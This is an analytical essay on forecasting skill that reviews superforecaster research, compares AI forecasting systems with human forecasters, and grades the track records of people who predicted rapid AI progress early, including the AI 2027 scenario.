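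The name "superforecaster" can mislead because it suggests a separate kind of person. A forum post, *Are “superforecasters” a real phenomenon?*, quotes the blogger Scott Alexander's objection that the researchers simply set the cutoff at the top 2%. Alexander knew of no evidence of a gap in ability at that point, so people who just missed the cutoff may be almost as good as those who just made it.

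### What accurate forecasters do

*The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015), another paper from the project, profiles the best forecasters. They did better on tests of reasoning and pattern detection, knew more about politics and were more open to evidence against their own views. They spent longer on each forecast, revised it more often and treated forecasting as a skill that needs practice.

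AI Impacts reports that a statistical model built from such traits and habits had a correlation of 0.64 with accuracy, so it predicted a person's score about as well as the previous year's score did. Most of these links are only correlations. Making a careless person revise more often might not help, for example, if people revise often mainly because the subject interests them. The evidence for the effect of training is stronger because the researchers assigned the training at random.

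*Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020) examined how 515 participants who worked alone revised their forecasts. It used half of each person's questions to measure habits and the other half to measure accuracy. The average participant made two forecasts per question and changed their estimate by 20 percentage points at each revision, while superforecasters made about five forecasts and changed theirs by 11 points.

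People who revised often and in small steps scored 0.146 on the halved scale, compared with 0.216 for people who revised rarely and in large steps. About 85% of the gap came from the frequent revisers' better discrimination and the rest from their better calibration.

People who revised their forecasts in small steps were more accurate because their first forecasts were better, so they had less to correct. Frequent revisers started out no more accurate than others but improved as news came in. They also followed more news links and knew more about politics, while people who revised in small steps did better on reasoning tests.

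Atanasov and colleagues also found that participants had underreacted slightly when revising their forecasts. They recalculated every participant's final forecast as if each revision had been up to 30% smaller or larger. Smaller revisions made the forecasts up to 4% less accurate, while revisions 20% to 30% larger made them 0.3% more accurate.

The test that compares how much a forecast moves with how much its uncertainty falls, which researchers have also applied to share prices, gave a different result. By that test, most participants moved their forecasts too much, and only those who revised in small steps came close to the right amount. Both findings could be true if people's revisions included a lot of random back-and-forth that brought them no closer to the truth.

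### Bias, information and noise

*Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) presents a model for separating random error of that kind from other reasons for being wrong. It illustrates the model with a forecaster who has to give the chance that two tosses of a fair coin both come up heads. With no other information, the right answer is 25%.

- **Information.** A forecaster who learns the result of the first toss says 0% after tails and 50% after heads. The answers vary, but they vary with the truth.
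- **Bias.** A forecaster who wrongly believes the coin lands heads 60% of the time says 36%, which is too high in every round.
- **Noise.** A forecaster who hears the result of some unrelated toss, and mistakes it for the first, also says 0% or 50%, but the answers have nothing to do with the outcome.

The full model imagines a quantity Z that adds up every signal relevant to an event, and the event happens if Z is above zero. The forecaster bases a probability on F, an imperfect reading of Z. Then:

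- bias = average of F − average of Z
- information = covariance of F and Z (how far the two rise and fall together)
- noise = variance of F − covariance of F and Z

The model sets the variance of Z at 1, so information runs from 0, for someone who knows nothing useful, to 1, for someone who knows everything. Satopää and colleagues applied the model to forecasts that participants made 30 days before each question's outcome. They coded the questions so that "yes" always meant a change from the status quo. The last column below gives each component's share of the superforecasters' advantage, averaged over the six orders of removing the three differences.

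| Component | Untrained people working alone | Superforecasters | Share of the superforecasters' advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | 0.36 | −0.09 | about a third |
| Information | 0.32 | 0.60 | about a sixth |
| Noise | 1.02 | 0.28 | about half |

The largest part of the superforecasters' edge came from less random error, or noise, in their forecasts. The breakdown is almost the same when they are compared with trained teams instead of untrained individuals. Satopää and colleagues conclude that discipline helps superforecasters more than an unusual ability to interpret the news. They add that selecting the top 2% itself favoured people with little noise, since an erratic forecaster was very unlikely to qualify. The noise figure may also include systematic errors that the model does not capture.

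The bias figures matter most for the claim that people underreact, because a positive bias means expecting too much change. The model's estimates imply that untrained volunteers gave change an average probability of 37%, when it happened in only about 20% of cases. The superforecasters' average was 21%. Untrained volunteers therefore overestimated change on questions about geopolitics over a few months, whereas people underestimate it in fast-growing technologies.

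### Do the same habits fail when a trend is steep?

Someone who knew only that change came 20% of the time, and answered 20% to every question in that tournament, would score 0.16. In a field where 60% of the proposed changes happen, the same answers would score 0.40, much worse than answering 50% each time. Superforecasters know far more than that, but part of their advantage came from knowing better how rarely things change.

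The three components of the superforecasters' advantage probably don't carry over equally to a new subject. Random error makes forecasts worse on any subject, so low noise should help as much with batteries and benchmarks as with elections. Better information carries over only if the forecaster follows the new subject, and in 2022 some superforecasters missed a published AI result. A sense that change is rare could make forecasts worse. If superforecasters kept their 21% average in a field where change was three times as common, they would have a large bias under the model. This is an inference from geopolitical data, but it would explain how disciplined forecasters could make forecasts that are consistently too low.

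Updating in small steps could also be too slow. In the most changeable urn game with the clearest signals, a player's estimate should rise from 10% to 92% after two blue balls in a row. A player who raised it by 11 points each time would have reached only 32%.

Another risk is that forecasters round small chances down to zero. About ten days before questions closed, superforecasters became more biased than ordinary teams, this time towards expecting no change. Satopää and colleagues suspect that they were cutting forecasts of perhaps 5% to almost zero in the hope of coming first. This usually worked in that tournament. Of the events that superforecasters gave less than a 5% chance five days before the end, 99% did not happen. Such rounding would hurt accuracy much more in a field with frequent surprises.

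The superforecasters, however, made small revisions because their first forecasts were good and needed little correction, not because they held back. Atanasov and colleagues' simulation shows that artificially shrinking those revisions would have made their forecasts less accurate. A forecaster who usually makes small revisions can still make a large one when the evidence is strong.

Forecasters who respect base rates can still expect large changes. The project's training taught participants to start from how often similar things had happened before, and to extrapolate over time when a question concerned a continuous quantity. If a quantity has doubled every year for a decade, the natural base rate is another doubling the next year.

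The difficulty is choosing which past cases count as similar. Suppose the best score on an AI benchmark has risen from 20% to 45% in a year, and a forecaster has to predict whether it will pass 70% within another year. The forecaster might look at how often scores on tests of all kinds rise by 25 points in a year, which is rare, or at how often AI scores rising this fast have kept rising, which has been common in recent years. Both base rates are reasonable, and the general habits of good forecasting don't determine which to use.

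The direct evidence on changing conditions comes from Atanasov and colleagues, who warn that their results may not hold where large shifts are common. They think the risk is small because the tournament included the Arab Spring and the Greek financial crisis, but their breakdown by question type is less reassuring. On questions that had a deadline and ended with no change, people who updated in steps one standard deviation smaller scored 0.087 standard deviations better. On all other questions, the advantage was about two-thirds smaller, at 0.028, and was not statistically significant. The second estimate is rougher because only 165 people had answered enough of those questions, compared with 482 for the first kind.

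Some of the ability behind good forecasting seems to be general. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov, 2023), a review of ways to identify skilled forecasters, notes that accurate forecasters tend to do well on other quantitative and logical tasks. A superforecaster probably has an advantage over an ordinary person on almost any subject, but not necessarily over someone who knows how fast a particular technology has been improving.

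### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems now have many of the same strengths. ForecastBench is a benchmark that asks them about future events and compares them with superforecasters. In July 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters' median. The best of them, from the company Cassi AI, had a p-value of 0.41, meaning that if the two were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one 41% of the time. Systems from xAI and Google DeepMind had p-values of about 0.15.

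ForecastBench has two types of question. It generates one type automatically from records such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of armed conflicts, and takes the other from prediction markets and forecasting websites. AI had matched superforecasters on the automatic questions by May, which is unsurprising since software can look up a great deal of data. According to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, superforecasters were still almost 50% more accurate than the nearest AI system on the market questions in early 2026. By July, Cassi's system ranked above them on those questions too.

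Good Judgment sells superforecasters' forecasts, so it has a commercial interest in the comparison, but its objections have some force. The superforecasters answered their questions in 2024, and the AI systems answer different ones, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment for difficulty. The institute concedes that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time, and it planned to question superforecasters again in autumn 2026. Developers also enter many systems, and one might pass the mark by luck. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that some market questions are close to data look-ups, such as whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo, and that AI systems may be borrowing market prices instead of making their own forecasts.

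Metaculus avoids the problem of old answers by having ten professional forecasters compete with bots on the same questions. The table shows by how much the professionals beat a team of the ten best bots.

| Season | Professionals' average lead, in points per question |
|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | 11.3 |
| October to December 2024 | 8.9 |
| January to March 2025 | 17.7 |
| April to June 2025 | 20.0 |
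| Spring 2026 | 1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | 0.26 |

The summer lead was far from statistically significant (p = 0.935; Wilson 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). A gap that small doesn't prove that the two sides are equal. In spring, the margin of error ran from a professional lead of almost 5 points to a bot lead of more than 2 (Metaculus, *FutureEval Spring Results*). The result also depends on choosing the ten best bots, since a team of all 274 lost by 12 points in summer. Human professionals took the top four individual places.

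These systems use methods similar to the superforecasters'. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes one that equalled superforecasters on ForecastBench but did slightly worse than market prices on a harder set of questions. Several copies of a language model search the news and forecast independently, because a single forecast varies from run to run. Another copy then looks up the points on which they disagree. Pooling the forecasts reduces random error, and having less random error was also the largest part of the superforecasters' advantage.

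Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, thinks the main advantage of AI systems is speed. For one question, the company's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) argues that an AI system can base almost every part of a forecast on historical base rates and detailed analysis, where a person would have to take shortcuts. If base rates mislead people about steep trends, such a system could make the same mistake in more parts of its forecast.

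Researchers have asked AI systems forecasting questions about technology, but usually mixed with questions on other subjects. Metaculus' *FutureEval Forecasting Bot Maker Survey* lists science, technology and AI among the subjects of its tournaments, along with health and geopolitics. The headline scores combine all of these subjects, so they don't show how well the bots forecast technology alone.

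Early signs suggest that forecasting skill carries over poorly to AI progress. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. For example, in the summer of 2026 they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year. But Alexander also reports that some experts don't think there is a general problem.

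The way developers adjust these systems' forecasts could make such misses more likely. Alur and colleagues found that language models give probabilities too close to 50%, such as 60% for an event that should get 85%, so the researchers make the forecasts more extreme. One simple adjustment squares the odds, which turns a forecast of 20% (odds of 1 to 4) into about 6% (1 to 16). This improves accuracy on questions where most unlikely events don't happen. In a field that is speeding up, it could push a sensible 20% down to a figure that proves far too low within months. It is unknown whether this adjustment contributed to the 5% forecast.

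Good Judgment's Warren Hatch told the New York Times that machines are "backward looking by definition", which leaves room for humans when data are sparse and conditions are changing. But trend extrapolation also relies only on past data, and it has done well at predicting the rise of AI forecasters. In a survey published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the ForecastBench baseline by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033. According to *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026), people who extended the line on the chart had long expected it in 2026 or 2027. AI matched the baseline only five months after the survey appeared, but clearly beating it is harder, so the superforecasters' 2028 estimate may still prove close.

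## People who expected rapid AI progress early

The people who expected AI to match superforecasters by 2026 or 2027 got those dates by extending a trend line. Some people who work on AI claim more broadly that a small group has foreseen its progress for years while nearly everyone else has missed it. Several of them published predictions with dates, which we can check against events.

### The claim and its holders

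The boldest claim that some people saw rapid AI progress coming is in *Situational Awareness* (2024), a series of essays by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. He estimated that a few hundred people, mostly in San Francisco and the AI companies, understood what was about to happen. He wrote that others had called them crazy, but "they trusted the trendlines" and so correctly predicted the advances of the past few years. He left open whether they would be right about the next few.

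Julian Schrittwieser, an Anthropic researcher who helped build DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo, made a similar complaint in a September 2025 blog post, *Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again*. According to the trade publication PPC Land, he compared commentators who thought AI progress had stalled with the politicians and journalists of early 2020, who kept treating the pandemic as "a remote possibility or a localized phenomenon" long after the trend in cases made its scale obvious.

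The comparison between AI progress and the 2020 epidemic supports criticism of the commentators better than it supports the AI trend. Epidemics grow exponentially because each infected person infects others, but nobody has an equally good explanation of why the length of the tasks AI can complete should double at a steady rate. In many countries, the epidemic's growth in spring 2020 also stopped within weeks, once people stayed at home.

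Schrittwieser's own predictions have done well so far. In September 2025 the best systems succeeded half the time on software tasks of about two hours, and that length had been doubling every seven months. He expected it to reach eight hours by mid-2026, slightly sooner than that trend implied. Claude Opus 4.6 reached an estimated 12 hours early in 2026, so even he was too cautious. He also expected at least one system to match human experts across many industries before the end of 2026. This is harder to judge, because the test he relied on uses well-defined tasks with complete instructions, unlike much professional work.

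Aschenbrenner estimated that the computing power used to train the best models was growing about threefold a year (half an order of magnitude), and that better algorithms added a similar gain. Together these make a tenfold increase each year, or 10,000-fold in four years. He judged that AI had gone from the level of a preschooler to that of a smart high-school student in the four years from GPT-2 to GPT-4. Four more years of similar growth, he thought, should bring another jump of that size, so he called artificial general intelligence by 2027 "strikingly plausible".

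The growth of computing power can be measured, but nobody can measure whether two jumps in ability are the same size. This makes the last step of the argument, from computing power to school ages, the weak one. Aschenbrenner's nearest forecast, that machines would outpace many college graduates by 2025 or 2026, has come true for examinations and programming problems. His 2027 forecast still has a year to run. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a later review of the essays, finds his dated forecasts more convincing on computing and energy than on politics. For example, he expected governments to tighten security around AI, but the United States has since loosened some export controls.

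Aschenbrenner also has a financial stake in being right. In September 2024 he founded an investment firm, also called Situational Awareness, based on the view that AI will be the main driver of global market returns. The stake gives him a reason to persuade others, but he also loses money if he is wrong.

### Forecasts made before ChatGPT

In his December 2009 blog post *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, a year before he co-founded DeepMind, Shane Legg named 2025 as the most likely year for roughly human-level AI. His mean estimate was 2028, and he gave a 90% chance that it would arrive between 2018 and 2036. He wrote that he had been predicting 2025 for ten years.

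In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, Legg says that around 2001 he read a book by the futurist Ray Kurzweil and concluded that computing power and data would both grow exponentially for decades. He reasoned that algorithms able to use more of both would become steadily more valuable, giving people a strong incentive to find them. He expected that by the 2020s it would be possible to train a system on more data than a person takes in during a lifetime, and that this would open the way to human-level AI.

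Shane Legg's forecast about data was right, and his forecast about computers was nearly right. In 2009 he predicted that the fastest supercomputer would perform about 10^18 calculations a second by 2020. The fastest machine that year, Japan's Fugaku, reached a little under half that speed, and an American machine passed the mark in 2022. In 2011 he predicted an impressive "proto-AGI" within eight years, with basic vision, hearing, movement and language that it had learned for itself. DeepMind's Gato, which came closest to his description, appeared in 2022. Both forecasts were two or three years too early, a small error for predictions made eight to eleven years ahead.

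It is too early to judge Legg's main forecast of when human-level AI will arrive. In 2011 he described it as a log-normal distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail towards later dates, which peaked at 2025 and had an average of 2028. This implies a little under a 50% chance of human-level AI by the end of 2026, so its absence today is only slight evidence against his forecast. According to TIME, he also gave an interviewer a simpler version in 2011, a 50% chance by 2028.

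Legg has since grown more confident. In a later interview, reported in The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, he still gave 50%. But on 25 November 2026 he put the chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026). His 2011 forecast implies only about a 13% chance that human-level AI would arrive during 2027 if it hadn't arrived by the end of 2026, so he must have been persuaded by what he has seen since.

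He also now defines the milestone more precisely. According to The Decoder, he uses "minimal AGI" for a system that can do the mental tasks most people can typically do, and "full AGI" for one that can also match exceptional achievements, such as new scientific theories. He expects full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI, which would put it in the early 2030s. Someone who took "human-level" in his 2009 forecast to mean full AGI would judge his central date too early, though the early 2030s still fall within his 90% range.

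In May 2020, OpenAI announced GPT-3, a language model more than ten times larger than any earlier neural network. The pseudonymous writer Gwern then argued in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020) that such networks would keep gaining new abilities with more data and computing power. Many researchers had expected the gains from size to shrink.

This argument has proved right in direction, but its central claim has no date, so we can't say how early or late it was. Gwern also admitted to being surprised by GPT-3. Gwern's achievement was therefore changing views quickly after seeing it, rather than predicting it, though every researcher in the field had the same evidence. In later comments, Gwern credited the forecast itself to a few earlier believers in scaling, such as the roboticist Hans Moravec, whose dates had turned out roughly right.

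### Kokotajlo's story of 2026

The most detailed early forecast is *What 2026 looks like* (Kokotajlo, 2021). Daniel Kokotajlo, then a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, wrote the most realistic account he could of 2022, then assumed it had happened and wrote 2023, continuing year by year to 2026. He published the forecast in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released. In early 2026 he reviewed it with a magazine editor for *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026). The table lists the main predictions with clear outcomes.

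| Prediction | Year in the story | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots that are fun, erratic and good enough to pay for | 2022 | ChatGPT launched in November 2022 |
| Revenue recoups training costs within about a year | 2023 | OpenAI's revenue reached about $2 billion a year by the end of 2023 |
| The US and China fight over chips, with export controls | 2024 | Export controls began in late 2022 |
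| The chip shortage eases as new factories open | 2024 | The shortage worsened, and most new factories were late |
| AI plays the negotiation game Diplomacy as well as experts | 2025 | An AI did well against people in late 2022 |
| Developers make models work longer before answering, instead of making them bigger | 2025 | Reasoning models and agents became the main source of progress |
| AI assistants do useful work | 2026 | They do |
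| Economic growth doesn't speed up | 2026 | No large effect so far |
| Censorship and AI propaganda split the internet into separate territories | 2026 | Nothing on that scale |

This is a strong record for a five-year forecast. Kokotajlo told Collier that he had asked what the obvious next step would be for existing technology. A model that predicts text can be trained to chat, then to write notes to itself as it works, and then to work in groups whose members check one another. He said he "kind of got lucky" with the exact years.

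Kokotajlo also erred in both directions. Chip controls and AI that plays the game Diplomacy well came two or three years sooner than in his story, and he thinks he slightly underestimated how widely people would use AI. He expected hundreds of millions of regular chatbot users by 2026, and there are more than a billion. He did badly on factories, which take years to build, and on politics. He assumed that technology companies would keep increasing their moderation of political speech and that their opponents would build a separate internet. Instead, several companies changed their policies, and Elon Musk bought Twitter.

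He counts his doubts about self-driving cars as correct. That is generous, since driverless taxis now operate in several American cities, but the doubts in the story were about 2023, when they were closer to the truth.

Kokotajlo's essay gives no probabilities, so readers can't calculate a Brier score for it. It also makes dozens of smaller claims, and how accurate it looks depends on which ones a reader checks. In *Introducing AI 2027*, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander wrote that Kokotajlo "got it all right", then listed chip controls, Diplomacy and propaganda as exceptions. Alexander had worked with Kokotajlo on AI 2027, the scenario that post introduced.

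### Grading AI 2027

That scenario, AI 2027, appeared in April 2025. It is a detailed story in which AI takes over programming during 2027 and becomes far more capable than people by the end of that year. In February 2026, two of its writers checked its first predictions in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026). They compared the pace of progress on each measure with the pace in the story, and estimated that progress overall was about 65% as fast. In July, a preliminary analysis with more data raised this estimate to about 75%.

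| Measure | AI 2027 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Largest company's annualised revenue, September 2026 | $38 billion | About $65 billion |

The scenario's clearest miss was on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software problems. The best score was 72% when the scenario appeared, and it rose 2.5 points instead of the predicted 13. Revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario at the end of 2025 and far ahead by September 2026, according to Todd, who supplies the last row, even though many readers had thought the scenario wildly aggressive.

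The overall figure depends on how one combines the measures. Averaging individual predictions instead of categories gives 75% for February, but Lifland and Kokotajlo think that method is worse. Their treatment of the time horizon matters more. Progress was almost exactly on pace, at 1.04, when measured against the path their forecasting model implied, but only 0.66 when measured against the graph they had published. The graph contained an error, so 1.04 is a fair test of their model, but 0.66 is the right score for the forecast that readers saw in 2025.

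At 65% of the pace AI 2027 predicted, the events it places between the start and end of 2027 would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. At 75%, they would happen between about August 2027 and the end of 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo expect growth in computing power and research staff to slow, and when they adjusted the 65% figure for this, the dates became mid-2028 to mid-2030.

They also estimated, with great uncertainty, that no company had done a training run substantially larger than the one for GPT-4.5, released in February 2025. If they are right, AI kept improving quickly for a year without the growth in model size that Gwern's essay had emphasised. Developers found other uses for computing power, such as training models to reason.

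Their forecasts have moved both earlier and later since the scenario came out, but the dates are easy to confuse because they refer to different milestones. Lifland's median for AI that outperforms the best human experts at nearly every mental task was 2033 in July 2025 and had moved to 2035 by November, after early results from a new model.

The other is an "automated coder". AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines this milestone as the point when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In the first months of 2026, Kokotajlo's median for this moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved by a similar amount. AI Futures Project reports that the dates moved slightly earlier again in its next update. So neither writer swung from 2035 to 2028. A good forecaster should also produce revisions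 in both directions.

### One-year forecasts by the same people

One-year forecasts are less dramatic than a five-year story, but they include numbers that can be compared with other people's answers to the same questions. On 13 December 2024 Ajeya Cotra, who came third in AI Digest's survey, recorded predictions for the end of 2025. In a review for Planned Obsolescence, Cotra found that they were much too low on revenue and somewhat too high on almost every benchmark. The exception was FrontierMath, where o3's jump came about a week after Cotra had answered.

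Cotra predicted that the three leading AI companies would be earning $17 billion a year by December 2025, but they were earning $30.5 billion. Part of the gap came from the survey's outdated starting figure, which Cotra had multiplied by almost four. The same growth from the correct figure would have given about $24 billion, which is closer but still too low. Cotra remarks that this is the reverse of the usual belief that people underestimate AI's test scores and overestimate its practical usefulness.

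Cotra's forecasts for 2026 again look too low on revenue, and this time also on what AI can do. Cotra's median forecast for the three companies' combined revenue in December 2026 is $110 billion a year, with an 80% chance that it will be below $300 billion. Two of the companies had reached $100 billion by July. Cotra also listed five things that AI probably still wouldn't be able to do by the end of the year, and was about 80% sure of each. One was writing, from scratch, a mathematics paper that a top journal could publish. In September OpenAI published its AI's computer-checked solution to a Millennium Prize Problem. Cotra expected about one of the five forecasts to be wrong, but few people would have guessed that the mathematics forecast would be wrong by so much.

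Several of the people behind AI 2027 entered the same survey. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* gives their places among 413 ranked forecasters:

- Jonas Vollmer came 10th.
- Thomas Larsen came 16th.
- Kokotajlo came 41st.

They did best on the cybersecurity test Cybench, where AI progressed faster than the crowd expected, and on public concern about AI, which the crowd overestimated. They did worst where they expected too much progress, which was on SWE-bench Verified for Vollmer and on machine-learning research for the other two.

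These are good results, and finishing in the top tenth of a group that already follows AI closely is harder than beating the public. But the list includes only staff who agreed to publish their names beside their forecasts, and those who had done badly had less reason to agree. Among the 138 people who answered before o3's results came out, Kokotajlo came eighth.

### Company leaders, and a famous miss

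If the people who forecast rapid AI progress early simply expected everything to happen fast, their predictions should often have been too early. Todd finds this mistake mainly among the leaders of AI companies, and thinks it was small. Someone who assumed that what these leaders promised within six months would take six to 18 months would have done well.

That is an error of at most a year, but it also means that some things took three times as long as the leaders said. Todd's rule covers short forecasts and comes from his overall impression, not a scored list. If the same ratio held over longer periods, human-level AI that a leader promised in two years might take anywhere from two to six. Kokotajlo told Collier that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and some others at Anthropic and OpenAI were too bullish in expecting it by now.

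AI company leaders have private information, since they see models months before the public does. They also have a commercial interest in impressive forecasts, which help them raise money, recruit staff and win customers. Private information should make their forecasts more accurate for the next few months but help less after that, when the relevant models don't exist yet. Commercial interest should make them too optimistic however far ahead they look. Together, these influences should produce forecasts that are good over a few months but predict progress slightly too soon.

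Commercial interest can't fully explain these forecasts. In autumn 2024 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said that human-level AI might come in as little as ten years. By January 2025 he was saying three to five. His company had as much to gain from optimism in the autumn as in January, so something else changed, most likely what he had seen of the new reasoning models, though it may also have been what his competitors were saying.

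Some insiders have been wrong by years. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks helped make modern AI possible, said that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it was obvious that AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Ten years later, hospitals still train and employ radiologists. In 2025 Hinton told The New York Times that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. He said he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

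Hinton had better access to the technology than almost anyone and was right about where it was going. But besides reading scans, radiologists talk to patients and doctors, decide which scans to take, and answer for mistakes. His understanding of how quickly neural networks would improve was little help in predicting how quickly hospitals would change. Kokotajlo made similar errors about chip factories and political parties, but his forecasts of what AI itself would do were much better.

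### Access, trends or a taste for fast change

Inside access can't explain the earliest forecasts. Legg had no company in 2009, Gwern was an independent writer, and Kokotajlo used published models and other people's published estimates of how fast computing costs would fall. Even Aschenbrenner wrote that he relied on public information, his own ideas, general knowledge of the field and San Francisco gossip. The gossip is a form of access, and it may have helped him forecast the following year. But Legg couldn't have learned from gossip in 2009 what would happen in the 2020s.

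The people who expected rapid AI progress early all assumed that a steadily growing quantity, usually computing power, would keep growing and that AI's abilities would grow with it. In 2009 Legg made fun of people who had told him in 1990, and again in 2000, that supercomputer growth couldn't last another decade. Most forecasters who looked at the same charts expected the growth to slow.

Forecasters who extend a trend still have to choose which one. Collier argued to Kokotajlo that at almost any moment in history, people would have been right to predict that they wouldn't live through an industrial revolution. Kokotajlo agreed, but said there are always several trends to extend. An economist who extends the last century of American growth predicts growth of a few per cent a year. Kokotajlo predicts much faster growth because he looks at a much longer period, over which the growth rate itself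 has risen. The charts don't settle which period is the better guide.

A general tendency to expect fast change explains some of the errors. Legg's forecast for supercomputers, Kokotajlo's for chip factories and AI 2027's for SWE-bench were all too early. But that tendency doesn't explain why Kokotajlo predicted in 2021 that AI would leave economic growth unchanged through 2026, or why he expected the chip controls and the Diplomacy result years later than they happened.

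The early forecasters also relied heavily on one another. Legg took his argument from Kurzweil, Gwern credited Moravec, and Kokotajlo used Cotra's estimates of computing costs. They all expected more computing power to keep producing more capable AI, so their successes are closer to one correct prediction than to several independent ones.

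## How to test whether early foresight is skill

Someone who correctly predicted fast AI progress may have been lucky, as some people will be when many make predictions. They may expect every promising technology to advance quickly, and AI happened to do so. They may also have had information that others lacked, such as an unpublished result. They showed what people usually mean by foresight, which is drawing better conclusions than others from the same evidence, only if none of these explains their success. One correct prediction can't distinguish between these explanations, but they imply different results on the next set of questions.

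### Luck among many forecasters

Suppose 1,000 people answer five yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin. Each has a 1 in 32 chance of getting all five right, so about 31 people will. If those 31 toss coins for five more questions, about one will get all of those right too. A journalist who met only that person would see a record of ten correct answers in a row.

Now suppose that 10 of the 1,000 have real skill and answer each question correctly 90% of the time. About six of them will get the first five right, alongside the 31 lucky guessers, so only about one in six perfect scorers is skilled. After a second round, three or four skilled people and one guesser will still have perfect records. The second round is much better at separating skill from luck because the organisers chose whom to watch before it began. Superforecasters passed a test of this kind on geopolitical questions, but nobody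 ran one on the early AI forecasters. We don't know how many people made confident predictions about AI in 2009 or 2021 and were wrong, because few of them have reason to republish their mistakes.

A bold prediction that comes true can even be a sign of poor skill. Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang, who study management, argued this in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010), using a mathematical model, two laboratory experiments and professional forecasts from the Wall Street Journal. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 new products become huge hits, and a reviewer praises 90% of the hits and 20% of the rest. The reviewer praises 18 hits and 196 other products, so a product with a good review has only an 8% chance of becoming a hit. A forecaster who remembers how rare hits are will not predict one from a good review alone. Someone who trusts the reviewer will correctly predict 18 of the 20 hits, but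 will also wrongly predict that 196 other products will be hits. In this example, only forecasters who trust the reviewer predict any hits, so those who become famous for doing so will be the less accurate ones.

According to NYU Stern, Fang's university, people who overreact to signals are more likely to make extreme predictions. Denrell told Warwick Business School that Sohn, a forecaster celebrated for one success, had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55 in the two periods before it. Denrell added that even two successful bold predictions are more likely to be a fluke, but that depends on how many predictions the person made. Someone with an 8% chance of being right on each call will get about two right in 25 calls, but will get two out of two less than 1% of the time.

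### A fixed expectation of fast change

Testing forecasters again on the same fast-moving technology would not identify those who always expect fast change. The table gives four forecasters' Brier scores (lower is better) on ten questions from a field where nine of the developments asked about happen fast, and ten from a field where only two do.

| Chance the forecaster gives the fast outcome | Field where nine of ten are fast | Field where two of ten are fast | Average |
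|---|---|---|---|
| Always 80% | 0.10 | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| 80% in the fast field, 20% in the slow one | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| Always 20% | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.37 |
| Always 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A forecaster who always says 80% looks excellent in the fast field but does worse overall than one who always says 50%. A forecaster who can distinguish the two fields gets the same score in the fast one as the forecaster who always says 80%, so you can tell those two apart only by their scores in the slow field.

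The existing records contain only hints that some forecasters have a fixed expectation. In the 2022 tournament, for example, specialists did better than superforecasters on AI but worse on climate technology. However, the sample of questions is small, and a person with good judgement will also make some errors in this direction.

### Hits and false alarms

Psychologists have a standard way to separate the ability to tell two situations apart from a general readiness to say yes. *Signal Detection Theory*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, calls these discriminability and response bias. A doctor who diagnoses cancer in every patient will never miss a case, but shows no ability to tell who is ill.

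For technology, the hit rate is the share of technologies that took off which a person had said would take off. The false-alarm rate is the share of technologies that stalled which the person had also said would take off. The usual measure of discrimination, called d-prime, is:

d-prime = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a percentage into the number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve, so z(50%) = 0, z(84%) ≈ 1 and z(16%) ≈ −1. A person who says yes to 84% of the technologies that take off and 84% of those that don't has a d-prime of zero.

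Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022), in *False Dichotomy Alert*, put d-prime, a measure of how well someone distinguishes events that will happen from those that won't, at roughly 1.0 for superforecasters and 0.5 for ordinary participants on geopolitical questions. With a d-prime of 1.0, a cautious forecaster can catch half of the real events with a false-alarm rate of 16%, and a bolder one can catch 84% with a false-alarm rate of 50%. The two are equally skilled, but the bolder one would seem far better if researchers looked only at technologies that took off.

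Researchers can't calculate d-prime if every AI question in a test has a fast outcome, because there are no false alarms to count. The early AI forecasters' hit rates are impressive, but we need to know what the same people would have said about hydrogen, carbon capture or nuclear power.

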